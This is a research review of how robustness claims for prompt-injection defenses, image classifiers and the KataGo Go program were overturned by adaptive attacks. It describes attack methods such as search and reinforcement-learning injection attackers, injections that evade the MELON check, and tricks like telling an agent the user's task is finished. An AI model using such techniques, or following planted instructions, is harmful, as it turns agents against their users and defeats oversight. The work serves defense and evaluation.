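The main evidence that developers of language model defenses have published inflated robustness figures comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026. The researchers attacked 12 defenses, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported an attack success rate near zero.

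| Type of defense | Defense | Automated attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
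| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | Search | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The figures don't rank the defenses, because the researchers used different benchmarks and different underlying models.

In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier injections, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search queries the target up to 800 times per scenario. The reinforcement learning attacker gets five tries per session, with feedback after each, and updates its parameters across 32 sessions per case. The human competition had more than 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes.

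On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each one while the search ran only once per scenario, without restarts. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The collective result therefore doesn't show that a typical expert is much better than the search.

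Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most scenarios. The 12 defenses are therefore not a fair sample of available defenses. The researchers add that defenses that plan ahead work only for a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness.

### Stronger search or new families

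The study shows that weak tests inflated the published figures. It doesn't show how much of the inflation came from missing attack families, because the adaptive attacks both searched harder and used techniques that the static template lacked.

A large part of the gap between the static template and the search can't be the result of narrow training, because the template also badly underestimates the danger for a model with no special training against it. Against plain Llama-3.3 70B, the static template succeeded in 35% of cases and the search in 100%. Against MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of the same model, the figures were 5% and 96%. (The 5% is Nasr and colleagues' own measurement on their subset of cases.) MetaSecAlign's training therefore removed six sevenths of the static template's successes but one in 25 of the search's, though the median number of queries the search needed for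 a first success rose from 14 to 37.

The successful attacks were mostly familiar. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the search's output, which included encodings, other languages and fake system logs. The same kinds of attack worked against the prompting defenses as worked without a defense. A new technique did seem to matter against MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense. With the full details, it found injections that behave differently depending on whether MELON is running its check, and succeeded 95% of the time.

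Damianakis and Psounis come closer to separating the two explanations. On AgentDojo, against Qwen3.6-35B, the static template broke 10.4% of the scenarios. They then ran AutoPI in two ways, with 529 attempts per scenario. Reworking the template in response to feedback broke 67.0%, and 99% of those successes still used one of the template's techniques. Working through the whole taxonomy broke only 42.9%, but with 31 techniques rather than 20. Together, the two methods broke 70.6% of the scenarios, just 3.6 percentage points more than reworking the template alone.

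In this experiment, most of the gap between static and adaptive attacks therefore came from better use of known techniques. The same is probably true of much of the gap in Nasr and colleagues' results. But an injection can combine several techniques, so a success that kept part of the template may also have needed something new. The template was also a strong starting point. When Damianakis and Psounis tried it unchanged on another benchmark, IPI Arena, it broke none of the 41 scenarios. Reworking it broke 12, the broad sweep broke 14, and the two together broke 16.

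More importantly, nobody had trained Qwen3.6-35B specifically against the template. In the worked example, searching harder within family A would have helped the attacker before the patch, but switching to B would work better afterwards. New families should therefore matter most when a developer has trained on the technique the attacker uses most, and neither study isolates that situation.

### Defenses tested since

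Ma and colleagues accept Nasr and colleagues' results as a worst-case stress test but object that people often helped produce the attacks, which makes the method neither reproducible nor scalable. Their own attacker is automatic and needs few resources, but it generally succeeds less often. Against PIGuard, for instance, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time, theirs 28.0% and Nasr and colleagues' search 71%. The 71% figure comes from a different model, and that attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, so the gap isn't due to search effort alone.

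Of the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues tested, the ones that held up best limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize injections. Progent restricts which tools the agent can call, while ROPE and CaMeL track where information came from. Rewording an injection doesn't help much against such rules. Progent and ROPE kept the ASR at or below 11% in every category of task, but reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective overall and usually reduced task completion the most. Ma and three of the same colleagues also helped develop ROPE, so an outside test is useful. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them unchanged. Of these, 7.7% still worked against Progent and 8.3% against ROPE. These rates are lower bounds, since the attacker had no chance to adapt.

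Training has also produced better results than it did for the defenses in the 2025 study. He et al. trained a defender on deliberately varied attacks and taught it to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, although the developers ran the test themselves. Outside researchers Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released as a general model rather than a research defense, and none broke more than 6.2% of the scenarios. One of them, AutoPI, tried every technique in the taxonomy, so narrowness is a less likely explanation for this low figure than it would be for a single attacker trained only to succeed.

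*RAISED* (2026), which proposes another way to train agents against prompt injection, shows why a low attack success rate can mean little. The paper tested its model against PISmith, the reinforcement learning attacker described earlier. PISmith received no signal distinguishing better injections from worse ones, so it never learned to attack. This could have been reported as near-perfect robustness to an adaptive attacker, but the paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, omits the run from its results and limits its claims to static attacks.

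## Image classifiers trained against one weak attack

Adversarial training can teach an image classifier to deprive its attacker of the kind of signal that PISmith lacked. The classifier then looks robust against the attack used in training but fails completely against a slightly better one. Researchers have studied this problem since 2017 and can measure it more precisely than anything comparable in language models, because the allowed changes to an image are exactly defined.

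Most experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The attacker may usually change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written $\epsilon = 8/255$. Accuracy against an attack is the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image $x$ with label $y$ by

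$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how a tiny change in each color value affects the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, this would be the worst possible change. Real losses curve, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it further away.

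Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

If a value has moved past the limit, $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ moves it back to the limit. Testers often restart PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

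PGD follows a curved loss much better than a single-step attack does, but every step needs another gradient. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one-step training on CIFAR-10 took about 12 minutes and seven-step training took 69. The difference matters more on larger datasets, so developers had good reason to hope that one step would be enough.

### Catastrophic overfitting

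Wong and colleagues named a sudden failure of one-step training "catastrophic overfitting." *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one such run. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, training seemed to work. The classifier got 43.5% of images right against FGSM and 40.1% against PGD. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD while needing less computation.

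Around the 23rd pass, accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, doubled to 86.7%, while accuracy against PGD fell to 0.0%. Anyone who tested only against FGSM would have missed the loss of robustness.

The collapsed classifier did about as well on attacked images as such classifiers do on ordinary ones, so FGSM had stopped doing any harm. The attack can even raise accuracy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a classifier trained on FGSM changes of up to 16/255. It labeled 71.0% of unmodified images correctly, 88.5% after the FGSM attack, and none after PGD. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same kind of overfitting in 2017 and attributed it to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its change, so the change can reveal the label.

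What happens inside the network is fairly clear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ nearby, within the allowed set:

$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

This measure equals 1 if the loss is linear within the allowed set and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 when accuracy against PGD collapsed. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to predict the loss a full step away, and after the collapse that gradient was almost useless for this prediction.

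Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plotted cross-sections of the classifier's decisions and found a new boundary along the FGSM direction. A small step in that direction fooled the classifier more often than a full step did. Since FGSM always takes the full step, it misses the errors at smaller steps, and training never corrects them. The collapse seldom reverses on its own.

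A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with only four filters, the pattern detectors that scan an image. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the failure to particular filters.

To investigate why a network would become so nonlinear, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a faint pattern to each photograph that identified its class. When the pattern was about as strong as the attacker's allowed change, one-step training collapsed at limits of 4/255 and 6/255, although training on the original photographs had not collapsed at those limits. Much weaker or much stronger patterns did not have this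 effect. The network used both the photograph and the pattern before the collapse, but only the pattern afterward. They conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network rely on features that are easy to learn but that a competent attack would defeat.

### Gradient masking and the degenerate minimum

Three years before the name existed, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had described the underlying problem. One-step training minimizes the loss on $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, the image that FGSM produces. A flexible network can make that loss small in two ways. The first is to become robust:

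$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;0$$

The second is to make the attack miss:

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

They call the second solution a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer point toward the changes that would fool it. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two solutions because it doesn't include the maximum on the right.

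Their evidence came from Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Earlier researchers had trained a copy of it against a variant of FGSM that steps toward the label the network considers least likely. The table shows how often each attack caused an error when it could change each pixel value by up to 16/256.

| Attack | Undefended network | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
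| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One step, calculated on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The defense prevents more than half of the errors when tested with the training attack, but less than a fifth when the attacker first takes a small step in a random direction. On the trained network, the random step helped the attacker more than a second gradient step did, so following the gradient close to the image worked less well than moving at random. An attack calculated on a different network also caused more errors than the same attack with full access to the target (36.3% against 26.6%). This is a classic sign of gradient masking, because more knowledge should help an attacker.

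The trained network also produced less effective attacks on other networks. One-step attacks calculated on the undefended Inception v3 caused errors on 39.2% of images when tried on Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for attacks calculated on the trained copy. Training had weakened the attack itself, as well as making the network resist it. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system maximizes its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

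The weakening can be gradual. Vivek and Babu (2020) found in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* that FGSM and PGD caused similar losses after 4,000 training batches and very different ones after 60,000. On the resulting network, a longer FGSM step did not always raise the loss, whereas on a PGD-trained network it did.

### How close this comes to attacker mode collapse

FGSM has no parameters to train and makes exactly one altered image from each original, so it is narrow from the start, and training changes only the defender. PGD is not clearly a different family of attack, since it follows the same gradient under the same limits but searches better. The defender has made a weak search fail rather than learned to block one family, but the effect on the robustness estimate is the same.

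The distinction affects the remedy. Wong and colleagues suspected that classifiers collapsed because the training attacks lacked variety. FGSM generally moves every color value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so its attacks lie at the corners of the allowed set, and a network might learn to be robust only there. As evidence, they found that PGD's changes to images tended to lie further from $\pm\epsilon$ when it attacked collapsed classifiers than when it attacked robust ones.

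Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training a classifier with ten-step PGD but pushing every example to a corner before using it. The classifier reached 50.6% accuracy against PGD, compared with 50.5% for ordinary ten-step training and 0.0% for FGSM training. Examples confined to the corners worked well as training data as long as the search had found the right corners. In this setting, then, FGSM training failed mainly because the attack was weak, and the attack's lack of variety hardly mattered.

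### Remedies for one-step training

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point $\eta$ in the allowed set:

$$\delta=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

Wong and colleagues found that the random start raised accuracy against PGD from 0.0% to 44.0%, and to 46.1% with a step of 10/255, compared with 50.7% for seven-step training. But a step of 16/255 brought accuracy back to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the method worked with perturbation limits up to $\epsilon=9/255$ and failed completely at 10/255. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in longer training, the random start only postponed the collapse from about the 30th pass through the data to about the 180th.

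Researchers don't agree on why random starts help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that they make the average change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. In their tests, plain FGSM with a slightly reduced step did about as well (45.4% against 45.6%) when they stopped training before any collapse. But shorter changes can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli improved the method by no longer pulling the changes back to the limit, which makes them longer. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training stayed stable up to 11/255.

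Developers can also stop training as soon as the collapse begins. Wong and colleagues detected it by running a short PGD attack on a single batch of images after each training pass. Stopping early raised the accuracy of plain FGSM training against PGD to 38.9%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 85.2% to 71.1%.

GradAlign, the method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, acts on the nonlinearity itself. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

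$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

Training now penalizes a network for defeating FGSM by curving its loss surface, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the reported results, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training method | Unmodified images (trained at 8/255) | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
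| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 16/255, GradAlign is the only one-step method in the table that works. The two-step result at that size averages very different runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so even a second step doesn't reliably prevent collapse. The attack strength needed in training depends on how much the attack may change the image.

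GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, so it loses much of FGSM's speed advantage. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduces GradAlign to adding noise to the image itself, and reports that this prevents the collapse without the extra computation. Xie and colleagues kept FGSM but also ran three-step PGD on one image per batch, and penalized the network for responding differently to the two attacks. Their classifier reached 46% accuracy against PGD after 30 minutes of training. *SORA* (2026) proposes another fast method and still describes random starts and GradAlign with the settings their developers recommended in 2020.

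On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. At 6/255, accuracy under attack fell to 0.1% for the version with random starts but was 20.6% for plain FGSM, the reverse of the usual pattern. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

### Attacks from several source models

A network in training can weaken only the attacks that depend on its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues therefore introduced ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training attacks from other networks that were trained beforehand and left unchanged. They tested it on the one-step attack with full access and on attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For the transferred attacks, the table gives the error rate under the most successful one.

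| Training of Inception v3 | One-step attack, full access | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Also attacks from two other networks | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Also attacks from three other networks | 43.3% | 33.4% |

A developer who relied on the first column would choose the second row and get a classifier that outsiders could fool more easily. Going from two source networks to three barely helped against transferred attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the attacks from the network being trained, and only a marginal part to the attacks' variety. An attacker with full access who takes a random step first still succeeds against this method about as often as against ordinary one-step training.

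Tramèr and colleagues' larger network placed first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition that tested defenses against other teams' attacks. In the final round, average accuracy was a poor guide to worst-case accuracy. The winning defense averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks but fell as low as 11.8% against some of them. The defense with the best worst case never fell below 53.6%. It made random changes to each image before passing the image to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

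### Re-evaluations of published defenses

Gradient masking also occurs outside one-step training, for example when a defense is designed with a processing step that has no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced three techniques for overcoming three forms of the problem and used them to circumvent seven of the nine defenses it examined from a single 2018 conference. PGD training was one of the few methods to withstand these attacks. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defenses that their developers had already tried to test with adaptive attacks.

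Such work takes an expert's time for each defense. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated part of it with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, the third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli summarize a re-evaluation that same year of 50 leading defenses, which found most of them less robust than reported or broken by a stronger attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion put the drop for many models at two to three percentage points from the original PGD results at 8/255. The accuracy under attack of their own GradAlign classifier fell from 47.6% to 44.5% at that limit, and from 28.9% to 20.6% at 16/255.

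Gomes compared several attacks on the same classifiers. One of them, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone, so masked gradients shouldn't affect it. The table gives accuracy at 8/255.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
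| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The last two rows are published defenses. The figures seem to come from only about 200 images, so small differences mean little. AutoAttack's result was 34.5 and 28.5 points below PGD's on these two defenses, compared with between 1 and 8 points below on nine other published defenses.

PGD would have exposed the collapsed classifier immediately, but it missed most of the weakness in Adversarial Interpolation, and so did SPSA. Although the two attacks work quite differently, they gave similar accuracy figures, almost twice the one from AutoAttack. The true accuracy may be even lower, since AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound. There were other warning signs, though: doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered accuracy against PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and PGD with no limit still left 4.0% of images correctly labeled, even though an unlimited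 attacker can turn every image gray.

AutoAttack became the standard test for image defenses, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks adjust to each network, but it always uses the same four methods, so a defense may withstand all four and still fail against an attack designed specifically for it.

### Training on one strong attack

PGD training is the main counterexample to the idea that a defender needs varied attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier using only seven-step PGD, then tested it against other attacks.

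| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps (as in training) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD with a different loss function, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| 7-step PGD calculated on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The training attack overstated the accuracy by about four points, compared with nearly 87 for the collapsed FGSM classifier. The estimate is therefore roughly right, but the robustness is modest, and the strongest attack fools the classifier more than half the time. As expected, the attack with full access fools the classifier more often than the transferred attack does.

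Outsiders largely confirmed the result. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited attacks on them. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the best entries lowered accuracy only about two points further than a thorough PGD attack had. Wong and colleagues used a method from formal verification to calculate the exact robustness of a small PGD-trained network on handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under the PGD attack was 97.7%, and the true worst-case accuracy was 96.7%. They couldn't calculate it for changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training, because the calculation became too large.

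One attack is enough here because the allowed changes, unlike prompts, form a single simple set. Every change within the pixel limit lies in the same box, PGD can reach any point in that box in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction. If the search is good enough, there is no separate family of changes for it to miss.

The network must also be large enough to learn from a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

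### Outside the allowed set

The protection doesn't necessarily extend beyond the set of changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3, and it kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack. Just past 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply. Digits may be a special case because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. Rounding removes small changes but not those large enough to push a pixel across the threshold, so a network that had learned something similar would also fail abruptly.

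The same classifier still stayed fairly accurate when Mądry and colleagues limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. They measured this only with PGD, so the true accuracy may be lower. Tramèr and colleagues caution that strong guarantees against one class of changes don't extend to attackers not considered during training. For instance, rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

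Developers can widen the set by training on several types of change at once, which Wong and colleagues mention as an existing extension of PGD training. With $m$ types, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_1\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{S}_m}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Variety matters again because a search confined to $\mathcal{S}_1$ can't find a worse change that lies only in $\mathcal{S}_2$, however many steps it takes. The developer has to search each set well, and the objective includes only the types of change that someone thought to list.

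## What a defense learns from narrow attack data

A defense trained on one family of attacks might learn to recognize only that family, or it might learn something more general that stops other families too. Experiments have found evidence for both. One of the most recent suggests that training on a larger collection of working attacks can produce a weaker defense.

### The PIPETTE study

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model separately on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

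| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% (385) | 33.39% (187) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test cases lost after retraining, worst result | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The more successful attacker thus produced the weaker defense, and the same happened in three of the four setups that the researchers tried.

They attribute the gap at least partly to attackers' tendency to reuse a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, on task after task. Both attackers have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

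With only 40 cases, a gap of eight or more would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally robust. If neither collection made better training data, RL-Hammer's would still come out ahead in at least three of four independent setups 31% of the time. The researchers also chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the figures measure robustness on known weak spots, not in ordinary use.

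The two collections also differ in how the attackers were rewarded. Yin and colleagues reward PISmith whenever the agent carries out the injected task. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer is rewarded only if the agent also completes the user's task. RL-Hammer's attacks may therefore make better training data, because they come from situations in which the agent could have ignored the injection and still finished its work. But PISmith's collection covers twice as many tasks and has fewer attacks per broken task (about 19, against 23 for RL-Hammer), so it isn't more repetitive in every respect.

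Both collections added little that was new after the early part of training, by the researchers' own measure. That could explain why both defenses stayed weak, but not why one was weaker than the other. A cleaner test would change only the number of techniques and keep the attacker, tasks and number of attacks the same.

PIPETTE is the system that the researchers built in response. It sorts successful attacks by technique and pays the attacker extra when a working attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. Suppose that an old trick works 90% of the time and a new one 60%. With a reward of 1 for success and a bonus of $b$ for novelty, the new trick pays better on average if

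$$0.6\,(1+b) > 0.9$$

that is, if $b$ is above 0.5. Rewording the old trick earns no bonus, provided that the sorting is accurate.

PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. One reason is that after standard training, an agent may quit whenever its data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also the user's task.

Ready-made injections from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average, on both small models. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to four of the 40 weak spots (10%) on the three models tested this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. These good results come from varied attacks and the new check together, so they don't show how much the variety contributed.

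### Attacks from two templates

In the earlier experiment by He and colleagues, success against one unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after the defender trained on attacks clustered around two templates. That experiment came from the same three universities as the later one and used the same model, the same number of practice tasks and a similarly chosen set of 40 hard cases, so the two studies probably aren't independent evidence.

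The clustered attacks came from RL-Hammer. For each successful injection, the researchers had the model's compromised behavior rewritten as a safe demonstration, then fine-tuned the model to imitate these demonstrations. Failures on the unseen family rose from 108 to 129 out of 420 cases, an increase that chance alone could produce.

The average attack success rate over five attack families fell, but this may overstate how well the defense generalizes, because two of the five are the templates that RL-Hammer had settled on. The defender had in effect trained against those two, and if they stopped working, they could account for most of the improvement. It is much less clear what the defender learned about the other three. The share of clean tasks it completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

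Training a model to resist injections in one place can make it more vulnerable to them in another, even at a leading developer. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that training the model to recognize injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. The weakness depended on where the injection arrived, not how the attacker phrased it. One possible reason is that a model that learns where injections usually appear also learns to resist them less everywhere else.

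He et al. also tested what happens as an attacker's attacks become less varied. They divided two training runs of RL-Hammer into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on a family of attacks called ChatInject. A judge scored, from 0 to 1, how fully a fixed list of known strategies explained each phase's attacks.

| | Explained by known strategies, first to last phase | ChatInject success, first to last phase |
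|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.80 to 0.86 | 20% to 25% |
| Extra reward for unfamiliar strategies | 0.78 to 0.66 | 50% to 20% |

The trends fit the idea that new strategies make better training data. But the final defenders differ by only five percentage points, and most of the second run's improvement made up for a bad start.

### Covering more techniques

As Damianakis and Psounis summarize it, the jailbreak study *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Mahavir Dabas and colleagues, found that robustness to unseen attacks improves when the training set covers more attack skills, even if the number of training examples stays the same. This comes closer to the clean test because it separates variety from quantity, which the comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer can't do.

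According to the study, coverage might help because new jailbreaks often reuse and recombine strategies from older ones. A defender that has learned to resist those strategies has some chance against a new combination of them, though presumably less against a technique with no precedent.

Damianakis and Psounis cite *HarmBench* (2024) for a related finding, that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike the one used in training. *HarmBench* trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, which uses gradients to build a string of text, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. In one set of results, three versions of GCG never succeeded against R2D2. PAIR and TAP, which have a language model rewrite the request in readable prose, each succeeded 5% of the time, and another version of TAP succeeded 10%.

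These figures are weak support. Most of the rates are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 requests per attack. Asking for the harmful content directly, with no attack, also worked 10% of the time, so the readable attacks exposed no special gap in the defense. AdvGRPO protected less well against the DAN jailbreaks than against HarmBench's requests, which fits the same finding, although other differences between the prompts might explain it.

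Developers already act on this idea. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind trains Gemini on many kinds of attack because hand-written attacks alone may not prepare a model for unfamiliar ones, and OpenAI requires that GPT-Red not converge on a single style.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The game of Go provides a longer record of what happens after a developer patches a known exploit. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. It learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches for each move.

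*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacker by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

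The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing when a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But when they used the same method to train a new attacker against the patched program, the new attacker found a completely different exploit. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture.

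This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman level, and 72% even at 10 million visits. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded with a mild form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

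In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much adversarial training. They also ran nine rounds of their own adversarial training, in which attacker and defender took turns learning. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network's local processing of the board might cause the weakness. The table gives the results of attackers trained or fine-tuned against each defense.

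| Defender | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

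The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the work. In the gift attack, which is new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from both the gift attack and an earlier cyclic attack, but another cyclic attacker still beat it more often than not. KataGo's developers used only a few tenths of a percent of its practice games for this training. That small share does not seem to explain the losses, because the result was much the same in the nine-round experiment, where 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker.

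Given enough search, each of those nine defenders usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so forgetting wasn't the problem. But a separately trained attacker beat the final defender 81% of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

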